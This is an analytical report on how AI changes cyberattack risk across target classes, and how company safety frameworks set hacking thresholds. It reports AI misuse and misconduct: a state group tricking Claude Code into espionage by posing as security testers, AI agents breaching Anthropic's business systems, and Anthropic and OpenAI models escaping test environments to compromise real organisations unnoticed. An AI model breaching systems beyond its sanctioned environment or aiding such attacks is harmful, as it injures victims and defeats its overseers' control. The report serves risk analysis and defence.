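According to StepSecurity, ChainDrop reached another 433 packages within about four hours of its first malicious release. That speed isn't evidence of AI, because a worm needs only an ordinary program that tries each stolen credential in turn.

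The documented uses of AI in these attacks are limited, and neither of the following cases shows that AI found the way in. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to look for files worth stealing. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* says that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like and that attackers are starting to probe AI coding systems.

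AI tools have also become targets. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the record of the malicious keyv release, describes settings that would run the malware when a programmer or an AI coding agent opened an infected project. OpenSourceMalware reports over 700 malicious "skills", or add-ons, for the AI assistant OpenClaw by the end of March 2026. As in Choi's model, this harm comes from victims' own use of AI, so it isn't uplift.

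Defenders used AI during the LiteLLM attack. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to suggest whom to contact (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*). When a package is downloaded hundreds of times a minute, saving even a few minutes could prevent thousands of downloads.

### Downloads, installations, compromises and losses

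A download means that a registry sent a file to a person, a company's archive, or an automated system that may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. An installation puts the software on a computer. A compromise requires the malicious code to run and give the attacker something useful, and a loss requires the attacker to use what they gained. Each of these events can be far rarer than the one before.

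Sources differ even on how many times LiteLLM was downloaded. PyPI reports 119,000 downloads over 2 hours 32 minutes, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 over 46 minutes. The length of the period explains most of the difference, but the two sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available.

The packages affected by ChainDrop were even harder to count. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 package versions with a combined 2 billion monthly downloads. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* refers to packages rather than versions, and Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) refers to installs rather than downloads. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*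 found that trackers' counts ranged from roughly 400 to over 2,200 affected packages and related files.

The 2 billion figure counts the packages' normal monthly downloads, not downloads of the worm. If the malicious versions had been available for four hours, about 11 million downloads would have occurred in that time at the normal rate, and many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

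Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers received the malicious update, and the attackers went on to break into about 109 agencies and companies, or 0.6 per cent. The attackers were spies who chose their targets, so this ratio doesn't apply to thieves who try every password they steal.

Figures for money lost are rare. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* counts $16.8 million in losses from four incidents. About half, $8.5 million, was stolen from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency service, in a theft Rubrik links to the Shai-Hulud worm. The worm spread in September and November 2025, but the theft came in late December, so a count of losses made in early December would have missed it.

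### Incidents that nobody records

The best-known attacks involve popular packages partly because these have many users who might notice a problem. Assuming a steady download rate, users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions about 60,000 times in the 79 minutes before anyone reported them. If every package needed 60,000 downloads to produce one report, a malicious package with 1,000 downloads a week could go unreported for more than a year. Automated scanners would often catch it sooner, so this is closer to a worst case.

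Some attacks last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. In about three years, the packages gathered a third as many downloads as LiteLLM's malicious versions did in two and a half hours. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that published warnings did not cover all eight packages, so a company that checked its software only against those warnings could have missed some.

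Datasets might never include the hijacking of a package with ten users, or an attack on one company through a secret flaw in a forgotten package, so nobody can tell from the records how often attackers exploit neglected code. The records do show that attackers with a choice have repeatedly targeted popular, actively maintained packages, and that the accounts and release systems behind those packages were often easier to attack than the code.

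## Recorded attacks with AI and where losses fall

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with modest skills took over more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the product. The owners had left the administrators' login page open to the internet, used weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity.

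### An attacker who moved on

The attacker seemed to want money and had no known link to a government. The victims' only apparent common feature was a FortiGate firewall exposed to the internet, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The attacker used AI at every stage, drawing on at least two commercial services, one mainly to plan attacks and write programs, and the other for advice when stuck inside a network. AI-written programs sorted the settings files stolen from the firewalls. These files contained more passwords and descriptions of the networks behind the firewalls. In several organisations the attacker then copied the database of every user's login details, and also tried to reach backups. Criminals often destroy backups before they lock a victim's files, so Amazon suspected the attacker was preparing for ransomware, but it doesn't report any ransom demands.

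The attacker did much worse against better defences. The attacker's notes record that attacks repeatedly failed because owners had patched their systems or closed the connections the attacks needed, and describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When a standard method failed, the attacker couldn't fix it or invent another, and "moved on to softer targets", as expected of a criminal who has to make a profit.

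Amazon learned all this because the attacker had left plans, programs and victims' files on a publicly accessible server. The evidence is unusually direct, since the attacker didn't write the notes for investigators. But careful attackers don't leave their notes in public, so cases found this way will tend to involve less skilled attackers.

The campaign shows that one person or a small group with limited skills could attack on this scale with AI. How much AI contributed is less certain. Amazon thinks the operation would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team, partly because the attacker had so many custom programs. However, criminals have for years used ordinary software to try common passwords on thousands of machines. AI probably helped more after the first login, when the attacker had to make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

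Amazon's account also isn't enough to calculate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because it omits the number of firewalls the attacker tried. With 600 firewalls compromised, the success rate would be 10 per cent if the attacker tried 6,000 and 0.1 per cent if the attacker tried 600,000. The number of victims is uncertain too. Some organisations owned several of the compromised firewalls, while others may have been companies that manage networks for many clients.

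The attacker's failures against defended networks may not predict how later attacks will go. By February 2026, no model had completed an attack on even AISI's weakly defended corporate network, but by autumn GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the hardened one without human help.

Criminals also attack firewalls through software flaws. AWS describes a ransomware campaign called Interlock that exploited a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall management software. Cisco disclosed the flaw in March 2026. Strong passwords would have stopped the FortiGate attacker, but this flaw let attackers in without logging in.

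### Spies who chose their targets

A state that wants secrets from a particular organisation can't switch to an easier target. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

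Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, some at major technology companies and government agencies. If a handful means three to six, the group succeeded against 10 to 20 per cent of its targets. The true share could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the break-ins it could confirm.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

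The group mostly used free, standard tools. A well-funded state could presumably have attacked some of the same organisations with more staff, so AI may mainly have let the group pursue many at once. Claude's mistakes reduced the benefit. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

This campaign is better evidence than the FortiGate one that AI can help against important targets, but important targets aren't always hardened. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or describe their defences, and the few that the group entered may have been the weakest of the 30. The Express Tribune reports that Anthropic did not release the technical data that outsiders would need to confirm its account fully.

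AI companies' reports are also limited by what each company can see. Anthropic sees how attackers use Claude, but not how they use other companies' models or models they run themselves. Around the same time, according to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, Google's threat researchers reported finding a different use of AI, in malware that calls a language model while running to write new malicious functions and avoid detection.

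Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists one group code for Anthropic's espionage report and 37 for Anthropic's September 2026 report on AI misuse. The first report described a single campaign and the second covered misuse more generally, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure a change in the number of attacks.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In 2026, security researchers from Cathedral, a startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI to break into Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they worked under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems.

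Cathedral says its AI agents got into Anthropic in under 12 hours through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, staff records and IT. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

Anthropic confirms that the agents entered a limited set of business systems. It says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights, which are the trained parameters someone would need to copy a model.

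The two companies disagree about how serious this was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it took as little data as possible and followed good research practice. Anthropic also told The Washington Post that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

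The incident shows that a company with valuable secrets and active monitoring can still be vulnerable through ordinary office software. It is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, because no public record shows whether the agents tried to reach them. A risk estimate should therefore put the sales software and the model weights in different target classes, even though they belong to the same company.

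The 12-hour figure does not measure uplift either, because nobody gave the same task to a skilled human team without AI. Cathedral also had a commercial reason to publish a success against a famous company, and it may have failed against others.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

The Record reports that Anthropic's models left a test environment and compromised real organisations by accident in three incidents disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic blamed the incidents on test machines left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests.

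None of the three organisations had noticed the break-ins. According to The Deep View, Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test records after OpenAI's models had breached the AI company Hugging Face in a similar way. A criminal wouldn't have done that review or told the victims, so three similar criminal break-ins might never have been counted.

The models were supposed to be attacking simulated targets, so three incidents in 141,000 is not a success rate. The incidents are also too few to show what share of victims usually miss an attack. They do show that an organisation's silence is poor evidence that nobody has broken in.

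### The NCSC's forecast

In its forecast to 2027, Britain's NCSC judges that there will "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with attackers' use of AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It sees only a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for defence by then. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95 per cent, and "remote chance" means at most 5 per cent.

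FortiGate owners with weak passwords would fall on the vulnerable side of this divide, but the NCSC's forecast also implies more risk for hardened systems, from different attackers. The NCSC thinks AI is "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent) to help skilled groups find and exploit zero-days, if those groups can adapt existing models or build their own. It doesn't estimate which side of the divide will suffer greater losses.

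### Which products attackers exploit

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. A third were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of a network also remained common targets.

WordPress is prominent partly because people watch it closely. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. If all 90 were in website software, these two companies were the first to report more than half of the exploited flaws in that category. An obscure accounting program may have no comparable company watching it.

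The totals vary even more by source. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws for the same six months and puts CISA's count at 82. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against vulnerable computers that it had put online to observe attacks. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list, so a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that attackers are ignoring it.

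Rankings also depend on whether flaws are counted by supplier or by type of software. Microsoft had more exploited flaws than any other supplier, according to Recorded Future (2026), even though VulnCheck's largest category was website software. Both can be true because thousands of people write WordPress plugins, while one company makes Windows and Office.

AI products have become targets too. Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted, 28 were in systems such as tools for building AI agents. Attackers broke into some of these systems to steal passwords, probably including those for AI services, and to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' computers.

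Attackers show little sign of favouring flaws that AI helped to discover. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent), close to the rate for all flaws. Like the count of Anthropic's discoveries, this count leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose by 45 per cent. Attackers may need time to catch up, since many flaws are first exploited months or years after disclosure. Counts of flaws also leave out attacks that don't need one, such as the takeover of 600 FortiGate firewalls, which would add nothing to VulnCheck's total for Fortinet.

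### Which sizes of organisation they hit

At least one in five incidents in 2025 hit an organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, an article on the news site Axios. The attacker exploited a flaw in about a quarter of those cases. Better tools for finding flaws would have made little difference to the rest unless they led attackers to change their methods.

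Verizon's figure of one in five incidents is a small share for businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees, because nearly all businesses are that small. If 99 in every 100 are, and they suffer only 20 per cent of incidents, each large organisation suffers about 400 times as many as each small one. Some difference is plausible because large organisations have more computers and more to steal, but 400 times is almost certainly too high. Verizon's figure is a minimum, because a small firm that loses money to an attacker often has no investigator to record it.

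### How concentrated losses are

Insurance claims provide some evidence that basic hardening reduces losses. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* reports that businesses with Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security measures, are 92 per cent less likely to claim on cyber insurance than those without it.

The certificate may not have caused all of that difference. Businesses that apply for one may already be more careful, or have simpler systems that are easier to protect. The figure also counts claims rather than their value, so a $20,000 claim and a $20 million claim would count equally.

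A few incidents account for most of the money lost. In a 2016 analysis of American cyber incidents, RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky found that the average data breach cost almost $6 million, but the median was only about $170,000. These figures predate the largest ransomware attacks, and Romanosky had costs for only a minority of incidents, probably the more newsworthy ones.

A common model shows how much concentration such a gap implies. If the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

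$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

and the costliest fraction *q* of incidents accounts for this share of all losses:

$$\text{share}(q) = \Phi(\sigma - z_{1-q})$$

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point, and *z*<sub>1−*q*</sub> is the point with a proportion *q* above it. Romanosky's average is about 35 times the median, which gives a σ of about 2.7. The costliest 1 per cent of breaches would then account for about 63 per cent of losses, and the costliest 10 per cent for about 92 per cent. These shares are estimates from the model, not totals of actual breach losses, and real losses can be even more concentrated.

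A loss that is small in dollars can ruin a small business. In 2020 the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated that a typical incident would cost a business with $100,000 in annual revenue about a quarter of that revenue, and a company with $100 billion less than a thousandth of one per cent. Comparing losses with revenue understates the difficulty, because most revenue goes on wages, rent and supplies. A bakery with $400,000 in revenue and $20,000 in profit would need two years' profit to cover a $40,000 loss.

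### NotPetya

One attack can cost more than thousands of ordinary ones. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began spreading through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't recover their files. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

NotPetya used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, the same one WannaCry used. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others on the same network, including some that were patched. One unpatched computer could therefore endanger a company that had patched nearly all the rest.

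The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. That equals the cost of about 1,700 data breaches at the average in Romanosky's data, or about 59,000 at the median. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. Together they lost roughly $1.6 billion, at most 16 per cent of the total.

The NotPetya attackers got in through a small software supplier, but some of the largest losses fell on multinational companies such as Merck and Maersk. A threat model would have needed to include the supplier to identify the way in, and the companies exposed through it to account for most of the harm. Nobody has reported any use of AI in NotPetya, but if AI made such attacks even slightly more frequent, the added losses would be large.

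### Victims, money and hardship

Counting victims and adding up losses can lead to opposite conclusions about where the problem lies. The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented group | Victims per year | Loss per victim | Total loss | Loss as a share of victim's revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small firms | 10,000 | $30,000 | $300m | 10% |
| Large companies | 20 | $40m | $800m | 0.2% |

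Small firms are 99.8 per cent of the victims, but large companies suffer 73 per cent of the losses. Relative to revenue, a small firm's loss is 50 times as large as a large company's. A police force deciding how many people need help would look at the number of victims, an insurer would look at total losses, and a government worried about bankruptcies would look at losses relative to revenue.

Suppose an attack like NotPetya also happens about once every 20 years and costs $10 billion. It adds an average of $500 million a year, more than all the small firms' losses together, but nothing in most years. With a 5 per cent chance each year, ten years of records have about a 60 per cent chance of not including one. An analyst using ten years of records without such an attack would underestimate average losses by nearly a third.

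If AI doubled the number of small-firm victims, it would add $300 million a year in losses, while doubling the chance of the rare attack would add an average of $500 million a year. The additional small-firm victims would soon show up in records, but the higher chance of the rare attack could easily go undetected, as with the soft and hard classes in the earlier example.

### What would have happened without AI

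Even a complete list of attacks and losses wouldn't show which of them would have happened without AI, and marginal risk depends on that comparison. Criminals without AI can also exploit weak passwords on an open login page. Suppose other criminals would have broken into 400 of the 600 FortiGate devices within a year, using ordinary software and doing the same damage. The AI-assisted campaign would then have added 200 break-ins and brought forward the other 400. Amazon's evidence can't show whether other criminals would have broken into 400 of the devices, 40 or 590.

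The same difficulty applies to large targets. The spies who used Claude might have attacked five of the same 30 organisations without it, or all 30 over a longer period. If they would have stolen the same secrets a year later without Claude, AI's marginal harm depends on how much the secrets were worth during that year.

Records of victims also leave out most of the organisations whose defences held. A list of successful attacks therefore can't show whether hardened organisations are missing because attackers failed against them or because nobody tried. The FortiGate attacker's notes are valuable partly because they record failed attacks, which targets rarely report and may never notice.

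AI companies could provide part of the missing comparison. When a company bans a group's accounts, investigators could check whether the group attacks fewer organisations over the following months. A fall would suggest that AI had been increasing the number of attacks, but the group might have cut back because it knew someone was watching. If the number didn't fall, the group might have switched to another model.

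## Whether risk frameworks should weight uplift by target

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which the company adds protections to a model or delays its release. Several of the hacking thresholds concern attacks on well-defended targets, but none takes account of how many potential victims have good defences.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can invent and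 carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

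The thresholds may soon change. OpenAI promised a revised framework that better reflects future models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios calls the work a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September rating still used the 2025 wording.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. Its two upper tiers for hacking closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical, but it sets a much lower bar for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion, would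 easily meet that definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, likewise has a threshold for automatically breaking into a corporate network protected by best practice.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't mention hardening in its threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is closer to marginal risk than OpenAI's wording because it concerns added harm rather than ability alone. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and risks from misaligned AI, but not yet cyberattacks.

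The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. The policy uses the word "catastrophic" only for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to documents such as Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic addresses hacking risks through other efforts, such as Project Glasswing.

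### Harm that a threshold can miss

A test against hardened targets can detect a new ability, but it is a poor guide to how many more attacks weak targets will face. The FortiGate campaign, which relied on weak passwords, began in January 2026, before OpenAI had released any model it rated High. If the attacker was using OpenAI's models then, those models were below that threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold takes some account of the number of attacks. OpenAI gives the growing volume of existing attacks as a reason for the threshold, and a model can qualify by automating the exploitation of flaws in software that isn't hardened. But OpenAI's examples involve automation, and the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The FortiGate attacker, who used AI at every stage but still directed the campaign,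 fits that description.

The same post expresses relatively little concern about misuse of models that companies run on their own computers. It expects small-scale misuse to come first and be noticed, after which the company can withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing. When Anthropic's models accidentally broke into three organisations, none of the three detected it. Also, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

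A threshold also gives less information once models have crossed it. OpenAI rated successive models High between February and August 2026, although their hacking abilities were improving quickly. The shared rating doesn't show how much harm each new model could add.

### Looking for the costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed looking for the stages that hold attackers back, drew on Google's records of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incidents. From these they chose seven typical sequences of stages, called attack chains.

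For each stage of an attack, assessors consider how much time, labour and expertise attackers have needed, and how hard it is to repeat the work on more victims. A stage that usually stops or delays attackers is a bottleneck. Defenders can then concentrate on the bottlenecks that AI might suddenly make easy to get past.

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 challenges to test models on different stages of a cyberattack. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 8 of the 10 easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Those scores are long out of date. Their more lasting finding is that most AI tests had concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid too little attention to later stages, such as staying hidden and keeping access.

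One paper compares its collection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. In both, the result depends on how much weight each item gets. Suppose AI cuts the cost of guessing a small firm's password by 20 per cent and the cost of a zero-day attack on a large company by 80 per cent. If the two attacks count equally, the average cost falls by 50 per cent. If password attacks make up 95 per cent of the basket, it falls by only 23 per cent.

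Rodriguez and colleagues prioritised attack chains with a high estimated impact, and judged their likelihood using the activities of known advanced hacking groups from more than 20 countries. States often sponsor groups of this kind. A set of attack chains based on them may therefore suit a defence ministry better than a dental practice, whose attackers are more likely to be ordinary criminals.

The method can still be useful for weak targets if analysts repeat it for each target class, because the bottlenecks differ between classes. They also differed for the haulage company before and after it chose a strong password.

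### Estimating harm in dollars

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios to estimate annual losses, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method, such as criminals using ransomware against small firms. For each scenario, they combine the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success.

Some risk frameworks estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assuming the attacker must succeed at every step. With five independent steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 per cent, the attack succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, so a modest improvement at every step can more than double the number of successful attacks.

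The baseline estimates assume that AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues based them on case studies and security data, mostly from before criminals widely used AI, and an expert reviewed each scenario. They then linked changes in the estimates to AI performance on two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real flaws for models to find, exploit or fix.

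For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how the figures would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied the figures for the other scenarios. A program repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

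The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Neither test measures how well AI deceives people, for example, so they had to use hacking ability as a substitute. They also measure all harm in dollars, which is a serious simplification for attacks on hospitals or power stations that could kill people.

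Risk frameworks that use a separate scenario for each type of target can double-count attackers who switch targets. Suppose 60 criminal groups attack small firms and 40 attack large ones, and AI leads 20 groups to move from small firms to large ones. An expert on the large-firm scenario might correctly add 20 groups, but unless someone also subtracts 20 from the small-firm scenario, the combined estimate will include 120 groups when only 100 exist.

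Murray and colleagues pair some scenarios, including ransomware against small and large firms, to see whether AI helps attackers reach bigger targets. Pairing makes this kind of mistake easier to spot, but preventing it would take a further rule, such as a fixed total number of groups.

### A partial estimate for four target classes

The available evidence supports only part of a weighted estimate. The table gives results from tests with AI and losses from past incidents for four broad classes of target. The change in the number of attempts is unknown for all of them.

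| Target class | Evidence on success with AI | Loss from one success |
|---|---|---|
| Small organisations with poor upkeep | April 2026 models completed 2 or 3 of 10 attacks on a weak simulated network | About $25,000 to $170,000 |
| Neglected shared dependencies | A 2025 model found flaws in about 1 in 10 little-used browser extensions; success rate of attacks unknown | Unknown |
| Well-run enterprises | 12 of 12 attacks succeeded on a hardened network with nobody watching; an attacker took 0 of 15 computers on a defended one | About $6m on average, with one loss of $870m |
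| Audited critical infrastructure | Astra exploited a hardened browser and operating system; success rate of attacks unknown | Unknown |

The lower loss for small organisations is the Cyentia Institute's estimate for a business with $100,000 in revenue. The upper is the median in Romanosky's study of data breaches, which included organisations of all sizes. The $6 million average comes from the same study, so it is only a rough guide to enterprise losses. The $870 million figure is Merck's loss from NotPetya.

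None of the success figures is a real-world value of *p*, because the tests left out much of what attackers face in real networks. The two enterprise results also come from different models, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of a security team.

Two of the classes also overlap with others. Attackers use neglected dependencies to reach other targets. If a flaw in an abandoned package lets them into 1,000 dental practices, an estimate should count the losses under dependencies or under small organisations, but not both. Much critical infrastructure also isn't audited. A water company with ageing control systems may be as easy to break into as a small business and as harmful to lose as a power station, so unaudited infrastructure needs its own class.

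Nobody knows how many extra attacks succeed because of AI, but the loss figures show how many it would take to cause a given amount of harm. To add $1 billion a year, AI would have to cause one of the following:

- between about 6,000 and 40,000 extra successful attacks on small organisations
- about 170 extra breaches at the $6 million average
- one extra event the size of NotPetya every ten years

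Small organisations probably account for most of the extra victims, because there are far more of them and they are easier to break into. Whether they also account for most of the extra losses depends heavily on the chance of a very large event.

Suppose that each year AI causes 20,000 more small organisations to lose $50,000 each, a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that a $10 billion event would have a 5 per cent chance each year without AI. If AI raises that chance to 6 per cent, it adds an average of $100 million a year, a tenth of the extra losses at small organisations. If AI raises the chance to 20 per cent, it adds an average of $1.5 billion a year, which is more than the extra losses at small organisations.

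As with the rare losses in earlier examples, a few years of records can't show which is nearer the truth.

The ranking could also change if good monitoring is less effective than companies hope. At the average cost per breach, ten extra enterprise breaches a year would cost $60 million, but 500 would cost $3 billion.

The missing figure for shared dependencies is how often attackers will exploit neglected packages that many organisations run. A few attacks on the scale of NotPetya through such packages would put shared dependencies at the top of the ranking, even if nearly all neglected packages caused no harm.

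### What weighting would improve

Weighting makes it easier to compare ways of spending money on defence. In a hypothetical example, $10 million would pay for stronger logins at 50,000 small firms. Each firm's chance of losing $50,000 in a given year would fall from 1.8 to 1 per cent, preventing on average 400 losses a year, worth $20 million in total. A review of critical software that cost the same would have to cut the annual chance of a $10 billion event by 0.2 percentage points to prevent as much expected loss. The review might well achieve that, but anyone proposing it would need to explain why they expected it to.

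OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among decades-old problems. Fixing these would help weak targets most, whereas OpenAI's thresholds for its own models mainly concern hardened ones. An estimate covering both kinds of target would help show whether the company's protections and policy proposals are aimed at the largest risks.

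Weighting uplift by target could also help companies decide which defenders should get new models first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Another large bank might use that access to find many flaws in its own systems, but a company that maintains booking software for 5,000 clinics could use it to protect organisations that have no security staff.

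The choice of safeguards also depends on the target. OpenAI states that Astra's safeguards must stop criminals from exploiting unknown flaws (zero-days) in hardened critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. An attacker sorting through hundreds of stolen settings files may not need help with either. If most of the added harm comes from attacks like that, watching for one account working on many victims may be more useful than blocking a few more requests for zero-days.

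Companies could collect the necessary information by building on existing guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws exploited, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Companies could add the victim's defences and how common those defences are.

### Rare disasters and changing targets

The most serious objection to weighting is that the average can fall even as the worst outcome becomes more likely. For example, a model might slightly reduce ordinary crime by helping small firms repair their software, while raising the chance of an attack on a power grid. Governments may reasonably refuse that trade-off, because insurance and emergency services can cope with many small losses more easily than with a collapse of essential services. This is a good reason to judge severe events separately, but the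 smaller losses still matter.

Attackers can also make the weights wrong by changing their behaviour. If small firms adopt strong passwords, criminals may move to medium-sized ones or find another way in. Money allocated using weights based on last year's attacks would then go to the wrong place.

Analysts can partly account for uncertainty about attackers by repeating the calculation for several plausible patterns of attack. One version might keep the present targets, another might move criminals to the most profitable remaining class of target, and a third might add a determined state attacker. If the same defence is worthwhile in all three, the uncertainty matters little. If not, it may be better to pay for defences that protect several classes, such as fixes to widely used software.

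Target hardening also changes over time. In the PHP2Shell emergency, some owners reacted within a day while others might never patch, so an estimate of hardening made beforehand would soon have been wrong for both groups.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and "social adaptation" could reduce the harm from a stolen model. That may be a fair assumption for companies with capable security teams. The trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe would adapt much more slowly, so the assumption needs testing for each class of target.

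Companies could keep their target weights current by revising them roughly every three to six months, as often as Anthropic plans to publish reports on the risks of its models. But for an open-weight model, a single estimate has to cover several years, because the developer can't withdraw the model if defences fail to improve.

### Poor data and convenient choices

Missing data are a good reason to distrust a precise weighted total, especially when the change in attempts is unknown for every class of target. But a threshold based only on hardened targets also uses weights, because it gives every other target a weight of zero. Leaving those weights unstated makes a bad choice harder to challenge.

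Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single total. The figure of 6,000 to 40,000 extra attacks is what investigators would need to find, not a measure of how much harm AI causes. If better records showed only 500 extra successes against small organisations, the added losses would be at most about $85 million by the same figures.

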